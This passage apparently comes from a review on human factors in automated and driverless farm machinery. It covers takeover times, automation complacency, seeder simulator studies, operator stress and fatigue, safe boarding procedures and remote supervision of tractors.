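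Test drivers of automated cars in California were about as fast. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) gives an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds over 487 at Mercedes-Benz. These times were measured from the alert, and the drivers' job was to watch for failures.

**Distracted drivers.** Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, separated the stages of a takeover. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator at 120 km/h. One group drove by hand, one monitored the automated car, one read articles on a tablet and one played Tetris. The table gives the times by which 90% of drivers had reacted after a highly distracting drive, with a conversion to tractor speed.

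| Reaction | Time after the request | Distance at 120 km/h | Distance at 12 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres | 10–13 metres |
| Hands on wheel, feet on pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres | 20–23 metres |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 metres | 23–27 metres |
| Checked mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres | 40–50 metres |

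Kuehn and colleagues treat the last row as a sign that drivers had begun to understand the traffic around them. Many drivers therefore controlled the car for several seconds before they fully understood the situation. The distracted drivers made these checks up to five seconds later than manual drivers who received a warning at the same moment. Drivers who kept their eyes on the road and only monitored the automation were also slower than the manual drivers.

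The simulated car never gave a false alarm, which probably improved drivers' reactions. Lotz and colleagues cite research in which false warnings made later reactions worse. Drivers whose tractors stop for tall weeds may learn to respond slowly.

**The kind of side task** matters too. In *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, Shi and Bengler (2022) interrupted people on a test track after about 15 minutes of each activity. People took over faster from Tetris than from watching a documentary or from reading a text and typing a summary, even though Kuehn and colleagues chose Tetris because people find it hard to put down. Shi and Bengler explain takeovers as task switching. The driver has to replace one goal with another, then drop the old task's rules and recall those for driving. They argue that this goes faster when the side task resembles driving or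 lets the driver start switching early.

**Partial automation** may be the closest match to automatic steering, because the driver is supposed to supervise throughout. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes a simulator experiment where the steering reached its limit in a bend. All 32 drivers strayed into the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. A tractor at 12 km/h travels less than 6 metres in that time, so the same reaction time would often be good enough in a field.

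### What newer studies add

*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) covers 304 takeover attempts by 104 people. Previous experience of takeovers and familiarity with automated vehicles lowered the risk of an unsafe takeover. This is encouraging for farm drivers, who may go through the same handover dozens of times a day.

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, review the growing evidence from real roads, where drivers respond faster than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. But in one on-road experiment, drivers needed at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as in normal driving. The newer evidence suggests that Kuehn and colleagues' times for first reactions are somewhat too long, but it supports their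 longer time for awareness.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors behind dummy controls in the back of a car while a hidden driver imitated an automated system in traffic jams. The assessors mostly stayed alert, although their instructions allowed them to look away. They wanted to know why the system was handing over control. Eight experts on a short ride cannot represent ordinary drivers, but their wish for a reason seems just as relevant to a tractor, where a handover could be caused by a problem with the satellite signal or the seeder, or by an obstacle.

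Other researchers have studied what happens after the driver first reacts. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at TU Delft, separates the takeover from the evasive manoeuvre that follows. The takeover request comes 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead. A vehicle moving at 12 km/h would travel about 23 metres in that time. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) treats the first seconds of manual driving as a period of higher risk and records the driver's pedal and steering movements during them.

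The type of alert also affects how quickly drivers respond. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 129 experiments, which found that drivers took over sooner when the alert added sound or vibration to a visual signal, and when they were not holding a device. Metzger describes another experiment on automated driving, in which adding speech to a warning melody got drivers to put their hands on the wheel sooner but not to look up any sooner.

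Hand-held devices could become a problem on farms. In a survey of 312 combine drivers, reported in Universität Hohenheim's *Agrarsysteme der Zukunft*, two-thirds welcomed the idea of doing other tasks during harvest, and 70% favoured checking the weather. The road evidence suggests that they should do this on a fixed screen, which can also show the machine's alerts, rather than on a phone.

### How far road results apply to a field

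Low speed makes many late reactions harmless. If automatic steering drops out on a straight run while the tractor points 1° off its line, the tractor drifts about 0.3 metres in 5 seconds and 0.9 metres in 15. This leaves an untidy strip in an open field, but in an orchard it could mean hitting a tree. The tractor strays faster on a curve. If the front wheels straighten on a curve with a radius of 50 metres, it is nearly 3 metres off its line after 5 seconds.

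A tractor can also usually stop and wait, which a car on a motorway cannot safely do. This is a bigger advantage than low speed. If the tractor can detect the trough and stop short of it on its own, the driver no longer has to react within the 9 seconds. *Automated driving*, from the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, describes track tests in which people sometimes found it very difficult to take over even without a side task. DEKRA's Thomas Wagner concludes that approved systems must never require a driver to take over suddenly. In an enclosed field, a designer can often meet that demand by making the tractor stop first and then alert the driver.

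But stopping is not always safe. On a steep, wet slope, hard braking can make a tractor slide or let a loaded trailer push it sideways, so it may be safer to continue slowly to level ground. Stopping near another moving machine is also risky. When Torrance braked a tractor from 12 km/h, it stopped in less than a second. A grain cart following 10 metres behind at the same speed would reach it in 3 seconds, which is about how long the most distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' study took to first look at the road. In these situations, the machine should either slow down gradually and warn any nearby vehicle, or hand over control well before the difficult stretch begins.

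Drivers may also fail to override an unnecessary stop. In the second part of the partial-automation experiment, the car braked for no reason, and the driver could override it by pressing the accelerator. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do so, although the researchers had given half the group an explanation like one in a car's manual. A tractor driver who needs to keep clear of a combine should practise the equivalent override in the field instead of relying on the handbook.

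The driver's gaze is harder to compare with a motorist's. Someone watching a seeder through the rear window is doing the job properly and already knows part of the situation, unlike a motorist absorbed in a film. In Shi and Bengler's terms, some of the task switch may already have happened. But they note that physical changes, such as shifting position in the seat, add a good deal to takeover times, and a driver looking backwards has to turn round to see ahead. Without farm experiments, 2 seconds seems a reasonable guess for a practised driver facing forwards, and 5 seconds for one watching the implement. A driver who has to work out the state of several automatic functions could easily need 15 seconds.

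### Boarding a stopped driverless tractor

Farms also have a kind of handover that these road experiments do not cover. A driverless tractor stops because it has finished the field or its seeder has jammed. Someone drives out, walks up to it, climbs into the cab and takes over the driving. They do not need to take over quickly, but the danger is that the tractor or its implement moves before they are ready.

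Several things could set a stopped tractor moving while a worker is climbing aboard. PTx's tractor, as Bueno described it, stops for a dog and carries on when the dog has gone. If a tractor treated people the same way, it would stop when a worker walked in front of it. Once the worker went round to the side to climb the steps, the cameras would see clear ground ahead and the tractor would drive off with the worker half aboard. A supervisor in an office could cause the same accident by approving a restart without knowing that anyone was there. So could a colleague who starts the next job from a phone, much as Pottinger woke a tractor by text message.

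The basic protection is a latching stop, which stays in force until somebody deliberately releases it. Safety engineers also separate resetting a stop from restarting the machine. Releasing the button should only make a start possible, and starting should then require a second command, as on Kilter's field-spraying robot.

The person at the machine also needs priority over anyone controlling it remotely. A key or selector switch on the tractor can block start commands from apps and offices until the person who set it releases it. A seat switch is a poor substitute because it cannot detect whether the person in the seat is ready to drive, and it does not protect someone kneeling behind the seeder.

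General practice in machine safety suggests this sequence for a tractor with a jammed implement:

1. Tell the remote supervisor, who pauses the job.
2. Wait until the tractor has stopped, then approach from outside its path.
3. Press a stop button on the outside of the tractor.
4. Switch to manual mode at the tractor, shut down the engine and keep the key. On an electric machine, open the isolating switch, since silence does not prove that the power is off.
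5. Lower or prop up the implement, release any hydraulic pressure, and clear the blockage.
6. Board, and check that the parking brake is on, the transmission is in neutral and the PTO is off.
7. Reset the stop, start the engine, and confirm on the display that the tractor is in manual mode before driving away.

The fifth step deals with stored energy, which remains when the engine is off. A raised seeder can fall, and a jammed shaft can turn suddenly when the straw holding it comes free.

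The checks in the cab guard against a mismatch between the levers and the tractor's current settings. During driverless work, a computer may set the speed and hydraulic flow while the levers stay where the last driver left them. If manual mode followed the levers, the tractor might speed up or drop its implement when the mode changed. Designers can prevent this by requiring neutral before manual mode begins, or by holding each function at its current setting until the driver moves the matching control. Control engineers call the second solution bumpless transfer.

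The driver also needs to know what happened while nobody was aboard. A useful display would show why the tractor stopped, which part of the field is finished, how much seed is left and any faults. In Kuehn and colleagues' study, drivers often had to take control before they understood the situation, but somebody boarding a parked tractor can review this information first.

Returning the tractor to driverless work carries a similar risk. The person who cleared the blockage should be the one to release the lock, after walking round the machine and moving away from it. A camera scan before the tractor starts is a good second check, but it may miss somebody under the seeder.

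## How automation changes an operator's attention

Some faults never trigger an alert, such as a seed tube that blocks without tripping a sensor or a planned line that is in the wrong place, so the driver has to notice them. Automation frees some of the attention that steering used to take but also gives the driver fewer reasons to look.

### What a tractor driver has to keep track of

In *Thinking Ahead of the Tractor*, Irwin, Caruso and Tone (2019) asked 57 UK farmers seven open questions about what they need to be aware of when driving heavy machinery. The farmers said they monitor the cab instruments, the state of the implement behind, their surroundings and their own condition. The difficulties they listed included blind spots, tiredness, gaps in knowledge and failing to think ahead. According to a University of Aberdeen leaflet (2019), drivers also keep a mental map of the land and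 its obstacles. The university turned the answers into a checklist that drivers can adapt to their own routine.

Automatic steering helps drivers avoid only some obstacles. It can follow a line around a mapped well, but the driver still has to spot the trailer that a neighbour left in the field that morning. A survey of 57 people, who answered in their own words, shows how much of the job is left to the driver when steering is automatic. It cannot show how often drivers lose track of obstacles, or whether those with automatic steering do so more often.

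### Why people check reliable machines less

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards automation complacency, sets out what most definitions of it share: a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs badly as a result. The difficulty is that someone has to decide how often is enough. A driver who glances at the seeder's display once a minute may be checking often enough if faults are rare and cheap to fix, so missing one fault does not prove that the driver was complacent.

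Complacency usually begins when a machine works well. A driver who has just bought automatic steering watches it closely for the first few days, but checking it seems less worthwhile as time passes without a fault. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review written mainly with pilots in mind, describes how people who supervise systems that fail once in 10 million hours underestimate the chance of failure. Farm machines are unlikely to be that reliable, but a driver who has gone three weeks without a fault has had much the same experience.

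The driver also has other tasks, such as adjusting the seed rate, answering the phone or working out when the next load of fertiliser will arrive. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study in which people classified ships, calls divided attention an underlying cause of mistakes in using automation. It suggests that busy operators may rely on their existing opinion of a machine instead of updating it. A busy driver who learned to trust a blockage sensor on dry ground in April might still trust it on wet clay in October.

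The driver then checks less often and notices failures late or misses them. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. Experts become complacent as well as novices, so years of experience on a tractor may not prevent it.

A simple formula shows why this matters:

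U = F × m

Here *F* is the number of faults, *m* is the share the driver misses, and *U* is the number nobody detects. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Seeder | Faults in a season | Share missed | Undetected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, closely watched | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| New, seldom watched | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| New, watched half-heartedly | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| New, watched as closely as the old one | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |

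The new seeder has a fifth as many faults as the old one, but it leaves slightly more undetected if the driver misses 60% of them. The improvement disappears if the share missed rises by the same factor as the faults fall, in this case from 10% to 50%. Because that share cannot exceed 100%, a seeder with fewer than one fault a season would leave fewer undetected than the old one even if nobody ever checked it. Complacency is therefore most troublesome with machines that are good enough to earn the driver's trust but still fail occasionally, which probably describes most of what farmers can buy.

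The formula also treats all faults as equally bad. If one seed tube is blocked for ten minutes at 8 km/h, the seeder leaves a bare strip 1.3 km long, and the farm loses some yield. An operator who doesn't notice a person in front of the tractor could kill them.

Drivers' attention drifts even when they have a low opinion of the machine, so trust is only part of the explanation. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study of people supervising automation, found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Unlike complacent drivers, who stop looking because it seems unnecessary, drivers whose minds wander may fully intend to look. Telling drivers to trust the machine less would therefore do little to reduce mind wandering.

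### The Manitoba seeder experiments

The most direct farm evidence comes from a tractor simulator at the University of Manitoba. In *Impact of Automation on Drivers' Performance in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Bashiri and Mann (2015) recruited 30 students (28 of them men) aged 18 to 25, who had driven tractors for nearly eight years on average. They sat in a real cab with a field projected in front. Monitors behind the cab showed an air seeder, which blows seed and fertiliser through tubes into the soil. A Canadian research council funded the work, and Case-New Holland donated the cab.

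Half the students steered by hand and half had automatic steering. All of them also had to keep the seeder's settings, such as seed rate, fan speed and working depth, within range while the simulator disturbed those settings at random times. After 15 minutes of training, each student drove five 12-minute blocks, each with a different level of help with the seeder. Bashiri and Mann varied the order of the levels so that practice would not bias the comparison. They measured how long drivers took to start an adjustment after a fault. They also counted errors, including missing an adjustment, making one at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and adjusting the wrong setting.

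| Level of help | What the computer did | Mean reaction time | Mean errors per driver in 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | 2.04 seconds | 0.63 |
| Information acquisition | Flashed a box round the setting | 2.25 seconds | 1.3 |
| Information analysis | Also named the problem | 1.58 seconds | 1.13 |
| Decision support | Also suggested the remedy | 1.46 seconds | 1.1 |
| Action implementation | Fixed the problem and reported it | 0.66 seconds | 0.03 |

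In the paper, operators made nearly twice as many errors with partial help as with none. Across the whole group, the averages were about 19 errors with no help, 39, 34 and 33 at the three middle levels of automation, and one at the top level. The difference between manual control and each middle level was statistically significant. The abstract's claim that errors fell as automation increased is therefore misleading. Its claim that reaction time also fell is roughly right, although a flashing box on its own made no significant difference.

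Bashiri and Mann suggest that this might reflect differences between individuals, since some students made many errors and others none. But every student drove at all five levels, so a careless driver should have raised the error count at every level. The alerts may have prompted drivers to act before thinking, which would fit with 58 of the 126 errors being adjustments in the wrong direction. However, these errors were not significantly more common at the middle levels than under manual control, so the cause remains unclear.

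At the top level of automation, the computer did the job, so the figures do not measure the drivers. The 0.66 seconds is the delay in the simulator's electronics. Without that level, the results do not support the claim that more automation means fewer errors.

Automatic steering seemed to help a little. Excluding the top level, drivers with automatic steering reacted in 1.71 seconds on average, against 1.96 for those steering by hand, and made 50 errors in total against 76. Neither difference was statistically significant, though drivers with automatic steering made fewer timing errors. They also did much better when the computer named the problem in words, with 0.47 errors per block against 1.8, perhaps because a written message only helps drivers who have time to read it.

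These results cannot show whether automation makes drivers complacent, because the automation apparently never failed. *Heart Rate Variability in Response to Task Automation in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Bashiri and Mann, 2014) describes the same experiment in more detail. All the faults were in the seeder. The flashing box appeared as soon as a setting left its range. At the top level of automation, the computer corrected each fault at once, so a driver who paid no attention would still have had a perfect score. Neither paper mentions a missed fault, a false alert or a steering failure.

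In *Effects of task automation on the mental workload and situation awareness*, a thesis based on the same 30 drivers, Bashiri (2015) found that situation awareness rose as the computer gave more help, but dropped at the top level, where the computer handled everything, to about where it had been with no help. Mental workload was 18% lower at the top level. Alerts seem to improve a driver's awareness of the seeder as long as the driver has to act on them. If the computer failed at the top level, the driver would take over knowing less about the seeder than with partial help, but the experiment did not include such a failure.

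### When the alarm itself is wrong

An older simulation did include failures. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, had people drive a simple on-screen combine harvester for an hour. They steered by using the arrow keys to keep a drifting square in the middle of a box. They also had to avoid deer, with the help of an alarm. They could see the view ahead only while holding down the space bar, and they could not steer while holding it. Looking out therefore interfered with steering, much as it does for a driver who has to turn round in the seat. Twenty of the participants were young men from Iowa and Illinois who had driven tractors and combines. The other 120, half of them aged 65 to 75, had no such experience.

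Sanchez divided the hour into 240 intervals of 15 seconds, and the alarm was wrong in 11 of them. For some people it gave ten false alarms and missed one deer, and for others it missed ten deer and gave one false alarm. Both versions were right in 95.4% of intervals, but this figure makes them seem more reliable than they were, because most intervals had no deer. The version that mostly missed deer failed to detect one in six, and the version that mostly gave false alarms was wrong about one in six times it sounded.

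Participants learned how their alarm tended to fail. Those who had many false alarms looked out more when the alarm sounded and less when it was silent, and those whose alarm missed deer did the opposite. This was a sensible use of limited attention and is hard to call complacency, but it leaves drivers at risk if the alarm starts to fail in a different way. A driver who has spent a season dealing with false alarms for tall weeds has learned that silence means the way is clear, and will be poorly prepared when dust covers the sensor and the alarm misses an obstacle.

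The timing of the errors also mattered. Sanchez gave some people without farm experience all ten main errors in the first half of the hour, and they checked less overall than those who received the errors throughout the hour. Recent errors lowered people's trust, and a run of good performance seems to have restored it. Farm operators relied less on the alarm when it sounded than other young adults did, although they rated their trust in it similarly. Trust ratings may therefore be a poor measure of how closely drivers watch a machine.

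*Understanding reliance on automation* (Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) later reported the experiment with the 120 non-farmers. Its main weakness as a guide to fieldwork is that the system failed so often. People can learn a machine's faults in an afternoon if it makes 11 errors an hour, and Sanchez had told the participants in advance that the system was "very reliable, but not perfect". A real obstacle detector might miss something once a month, which gives a driver very little chance to learn its faults.

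### What automation takes off the driver

One argument for automation in the cab is that it reduces operators' stress. Burgers and Vanderwerff (2022), in *Vision and Radar Steering Reduces Agricultural Sprayer Operator Stress*, note that sprayer operators work about 15 hours a day in peak season and that steering is the most stressful part of the job. They fitted four professional operators with wristbands that measured skin conductance, which rises briefly when a person sweats under stress. The operators sprayed 51 passes in six fields, some by hand and some with a steering system that uses a camera and radar to follow the crop rows. Their rate of stressful events was 48% lower with the automatic system, and steering performance was about the same.

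*An Automated On-The-Go Unloading System Reduces Harvest Operator Stress* (Burgers, Kamarei and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of wristband during harvest to study a system that controls the steering and speed of a tractor pulling a grain cart while a combine unloads into the cart on the move. The driver stays in the cab but no longer has to hold position beside the combine while looking backwards. Nine cart operators had an average of 4.35 stressful events a minute with the system and 5.64 without it. The reduction was 18% when each operator was given equal weight, and eight of the nine had fewer stressful events with the system. For six combine operators the reduction was 12%, which could easily have been chance.

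One exception was a combine operator whose stress rate rose by 49% when the system was on. He was also managing irrigation equipment and deciding where 18 truck drivers should take the grain. Another, whose rate rose by 8%, was running a crew of about a dozen and had two damaged combines to deal with. Automatic steering in the cart could do little to help with these other responsibilities.

Raven Industries makes both systems and funded the harvest study, whose four authors all worked for Raven's affiliate CNH. Burgers led both studies. The harvest study drew its volunteers from customers testing the product before its general release, and only 13 of the 28 people who enrolled provided usable data. Most of the others were excluded for ordinary reasons, such as a software bug or too few unloads. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain. When Burgers and colleagues looked only at straight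 unloading runs and allowed for how steadily the tractor drove, the system's effect on the cart operators' stress was no longer statistically significant.

Still, some benefit is plausible. Driving a few metres from an expensive combine is demanding, and an operator who does not have to steer can watch the grain. Automated steering may also reduce physical strain. *Assessment of Comfort Variation among Different Types of Driving Agricultural Tractors* describes how drivers repeatedly turn the wheel, work levers and twist round to check the implement, and links strain in the neck and forearms to pain.

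Skin conductance cannot show whether a calmer driver is also more attentive. Fewer stressful events could mean that the operator has attention to spare for the grain and the people nearby, or that the operator has stopped paying attention. To tell which, researchers would have to count what the operators missed, and neither study did.

### Long days and monotonous work

Fatigue takes different forms in different jobs. In *Divergent eye–brain–heart fatigue signatures during sustained simulated agricultural operations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 experienced tractor drivers worked in a simulator for five hours, spending 20 minutes of each hour on baling, 20 on rotary tilling and 20 on sowing. Baling requires the driver to line up the baler and watch it constantly, while tilling is slow and repetitive. On average, the drivers rated the mental demand of baling at 82.5, sowing at 58.4 and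 tilling at 41.2.

During baling, drivers' pupils stayed wide and their brain activity suggested sustained effort through the fifth hour. During tilling, their blink rate climbed steeply from the third hour, reaching nearly 25 blinks a minute by the end, and their brain and heart signals suggested they were disengaging from the task. Hu and colleagues conclude that demanding work tires drivers by overloading them, while monotonous work tires them by giving them too little to do.

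Automation tends to turn demanding work into monotonous work. It would probably help a driver who is struggling with a baler, but it might remove the last thing keeping a driver awake while tilling a large, flat field. Hu and colleagues did not compare automatic with manual steering or test whether the drivers missed anything. All 12 drivers were men. They did the tasks in the same order every hour, so some of the difference between tasks could come from that order.

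Road research fills part of the gap. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. The Manitoba students drove for 12 minutes at a time, so the same decline would have had little time to appear. The harvest crews that Burgers and colleagues followed usually worked more than nine hours a day, and twice worked more than 17.

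The people in the simulated car also found watching the road stressful and demanding. This seems to contradict the usual finding that automation makes driving easier. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* cites a summary of 32 road studies in which mental workload was 20.8% lower with automated driving than with manual driving. The results probably differ because watching the road for 40 minutes in case something happens is much harder than just sitting in an automated car.

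Headland turns give a tractor driver regular breaks from monotony that a motorist doesn't get. On an 800-metre pass at 8 km/h, the driver reaches a headland every six minutes and has to slow down, lift the implement and turn. The decline seen in motorists may therefore overstate the decline during ordinary seeding with automatic steering. Turn automation removes these breaks, so a driver who uses it on a big field is in a position much more like that of the driver in the simulated car.

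### Checking that the driver is attentive

One remedy is for the machine to monitor the driver. Many cars with partly automated driving check for a light pull on the steering wheel, warn the driver if they detect none, and eventually switch the automation off. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of road vehicles, points out that drivers can defeat this check by hanging an object on the wheel. The check would not work on most tractors, because drivers turn the wheel to switch automatic steering off.

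The seat switches and activity monitors on tractors are cruder, and a drowsy driver can satisfy both. A warning that the driver cancels with a button is little better, since drivers soon learn to press the button without looking up.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would be harder to fool, but it would need different rules from one in a car, since a tractor driver who looks backwards may be checking the seeder. It would have to allow glances at the implement, the display and the ground ahead, and alert the driver only after too long without a look at one of them. It still could not detect whether the driver was thinking about what was in view.

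Sensors on the body are further from practical use. Of the 15 heart measures Bashiri and Mann tried, only five changed with the level of automation, and one of the most widely used showed no difference between the levels at which the driver still had work to do. Hu and colleagues had more success by combining signals, but their drivers wore a cap with 21 electrodes. The researchers also kept the laboratory's lighting constant because pupils react to light, and this would not be possible in a cab in a sunny field. Blink rate looks more promising, since a camera can count blinks without touching the driver.

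Any check of the driver's attention also needs a sensible response when the driver fails it. On a farm, the machine can often sound a warning and then stop, which is much safer than stopping on a motorway. If the check stops attentive drivers too often, they will look for a way to disable it.

### Leaving the driver something to do

Another approach is to give the driver regular tasks. The simplest is a check at a fixed point, such as looking over the whole seeder at every headland. If passes take six minutes and a fault is equally likely at any moment, a visible fault will last at most six minutes before the check, and three on average. At 8 km/h, that average is 400 metres of bad work. Checking again halfway along each pass would halve these figures.

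A routine like this needs no new equipment and does not depend on the driver suspecting a problem. The University of Aberdeen's checklist works on the same principle. But the checks can become a habit, and a driver who has found nothing wrong on 200 consecutive turns may glance at the seeder without noticing a fault. The routine also does not help with hazards that develop within seconds, such as a child running out from a hedge.

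Designers could also deliberately leave part of the job to the driver. Bashiri's results offer some support for this, since drivers were more aware when they acted on the computer's advice than when the computer did everything. But those drivers made many more errors than the computer. It would be hard to justify letting a driver set the seed rate wrongly every few minutes just to keep them alert. It would be better to leave drivers the tasks that the machine does badly, such as judging whether the soil is too wet or deciding how to treat a patch of weeds.

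Drivers could also steer some passes by hand. This would break up the monotony and keep their skills fresh, but it would also increase the overlap between passes and the strain on the driver. No farm study seems to have tested whether manual steering helps drivers notice faults sooner on later passes. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the timing should depend on the job, because an extra task would be more useful to a driver who is tilling than to one already overloaded with a baler.

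### Practising with staged faults

Drivers see few real failures, so trainers can create some. On a stationary seeder, a trainer might block a tube, disconnect a sensor or load the wrong field boundary, then ask the driver to find the problem. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) divides error handling into detecting, understanding and correcting. Training should cover all three, because a driver who notices that the tractor is off its line may still not know whether the fault lies in the satellite signal, the steering or the map.

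Evidence that people detect more failures when automation is less reliable gives some reason to expect staged faults to help. Staged faults make a machine seem less reliable than it is, which should lead the driver to check it more. Sanchez's results suggest that the effect fades, because people who saw all the main errors early checked less over the hour than those who saw them throughout. Drivers may have forgotten much of a single preseason training day by harvest. Short, repeated exercises would probably work better, and a dealer could include one in each service visit.

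Too many false alarms in training would also encourage drivers to dismiss real ones, and the farm operators in Sanchez's experiment were already inclined to doubt the alarm. Staging faults on a moving tractor could injure somebody, so this should be done in a simulator. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also warns that training may not be enough by itself. A driver who knows that a sensor can fail may still be too tired to look at it.

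### Machines that check themselves

The last remedy relies less on the driver. A seeder with a sensor on every tube can detect a blockage within seconds and sound an alarm, whether or not the driver is paying attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new seeder in the earlier example had a self-check that caught 80% of its two faults a season. The driver would then have to catch only 0.4 faults. Even if the driver became more complacent and missed 90% of those, only 0.36 would go undetected, compared with 1.2 before. A good self-check can therefore be worth having even if it makes drivers look less often.

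Designers have to decide how sensitive to make the alarm. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study with a simulated mine detector, illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms. On one setting, the detector missed 11 mines out of 50 and gave 6 false alarms in 50 trials without a mine. On the other, it missed only 5 but gave 12 false alarms. Both settings were right in 83% of trials. A farmer might reasonably prefer fewer false alarms about a blocked seed tube. When the alarm is for people in front of the tractor, fewer misses are worth many unnecessary stops, provided the driver does not respond by switching the detector off.

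The machine can also show the operator how far to trust it at a given moment. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with a computer's advice. The advice was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Useful communication helped people match their trust to the computer's reliability, but superficially human touches did not. A tractor could similarly warn the driver when dust or low sun shortens the range of its cameras. The driver would then know when to look harder, instead of having to stay equally alert for 12 hours.

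Self-checks fail when they depend on the same information as the function they check. If a tractor's satellite receiver is off by half a metre, the steering will follow the wrong path but the display will show almost no error, because both use the receiver's position. A second source, such as a camera that follows the crop rows, can reveal the error. On a tractor without one, the driver can still catch it by comparing the new pass with the last one on the ground.

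## Supervising farm machines from a distance

A driver in the cab can look back at the last pass, hear the engine labouring and feel the wheels slip. A remote supervisor has only what the machine sends, usually a map, some readings and a few camera images. The supervisor may also be responsible for several machines, or be busy with another job when one needs attention.

### From alert to decision

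Suppose a driverless tractor is cultivating a field at dusk when its cameras detect a pale shape on the ground ahead. A typical sequence is:

1. The tractor stops short of the object.
2. It sends the supervisor an alert with its position and some pictures.
3. The supervisor opens the alert and looks at the live video.
4. The supervisor judges what the object is.
5. The supervisor clears the tractor to continue, gives it a way round, or sends somebody to look.
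6. The tractor scans its surroundings again and moves off, or stays where it is until somebody arrives.

If the shape in the picture is an empty fertiliser bag, the supervisor can clear the tractor to drive over it. If it is a fallen branch, the tractor has to go around it, which leaves a small patch uncultivated. If it could be a calf or a person lying down, or the picture is too dark to tell, somebody has to go and look. The trip might take half an hour and turn out to be unnecessary, but a wrong guess could kill somebody.

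John Deere's system alerts the operator to poor-quality work and mechanical problems as well as obstacles, according to the company manager's article in TechRadar. Each kind of alert needs different evidence, since a picture of the ground ahead doesn't help the operator assess an overheating engine.

A supervisor's approval to restart a tractor can also go out of date. If the picture the supervisor sees is 40 seconds old, a dog may have walked in front of the tractor since it was taken. An approval should apply only to the object in the picture and expire within seconds, and the tractor's obstacle detection should stay on when it restarts.

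### Approving, setting a path and driving

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on road vehicles, separates remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person helps with a particular problem while the vehicle remains responsible for driving, whereas in remote driving the person takes over the driving. For farm machines, it is useful to divide assistance further into approving a decision and setting a path.

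| Role | What the supervisor does | What the machine still does | What the link must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a decision | Marks an object as harmless, or picks one of several suggested routes | Plans, steers and watches for obstacles | A few pictures and a short reply |
| Setting a path | Clicks points on a map or camera picture | Fits a path to the points, steers and watches for obstacles | Pictures and a list of points |
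| Driving remotely | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Carries out the commands, and may block dangerous ones | Continuous video and commands, with little delay |

Majstorović and colleagues describe two ways of approving a decision. In one, the vehicle sends its list of detected objects, and a person outlines one of them to mark the area as free. In the other, the computer works out many possible routes, groups similar ones and offers the best of each group.

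Setting a path gives the person more to do. *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision* (Panfilov, 2017) describes a 2016 concept tractor from CNH that could detect an obstacle but needed the supervisor to decide how to get round it. The road vehicles in the review may deviate slightly from the points the person clicked, because they still avoid anything they detect on the way.

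Remote driving needs the least automation, so it can still be used when a machine's route planning has failed. It also requires the most from the operator and the network. The operator may use a steering wheel and pedals, a joystick or a games controller. *HRI usability evaluation of interaction modes for a teleoperated agricultural robotic sprayer* (Hadzilacos, 2017) compared a gamepad with a keyboard, a headset with an ordinary screen, and a single camera view with several. Some systems for road vehicles add shared control, in which the vehicle overrides a command that would cause a collision.

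Remote driving could also get a driverless tractor to the field, a trip that usually requires a driver aboard. The German company MIRA and its partners are developing a tractor that works automatically in the field and that a person drives remotely between field and farm, over mobile and satellite networks. This is the company's description of an unfinished project, so it is not evidence that the method is safe on public roads.

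### Delay and lost links

A remote driver sees the field after a short delay because compressing, sending and displaying each picture takes time. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a tractor moving at 12 km/h travels 1.7 metres before the picture appears.

The driver's reaction and the command to brake add to this. If the driver takes 1 second to react and the command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the tractor covers 5.3 metres before it starts to brake. At 3 km/h it would cover 1.3 metres, so the simplest remedy is to drive slowly.

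Delay also makes steering harder. A driver who sees the tractor drifting right steers left, sees no change for half a second and steers further left, so the tractor swings past its line. Majstorović and colleagues describe a predictive display that helps by showing the vehicle's predicted current position. Delay matters much less when a supervisor is approving a decision, because the tractor is usually standing still.

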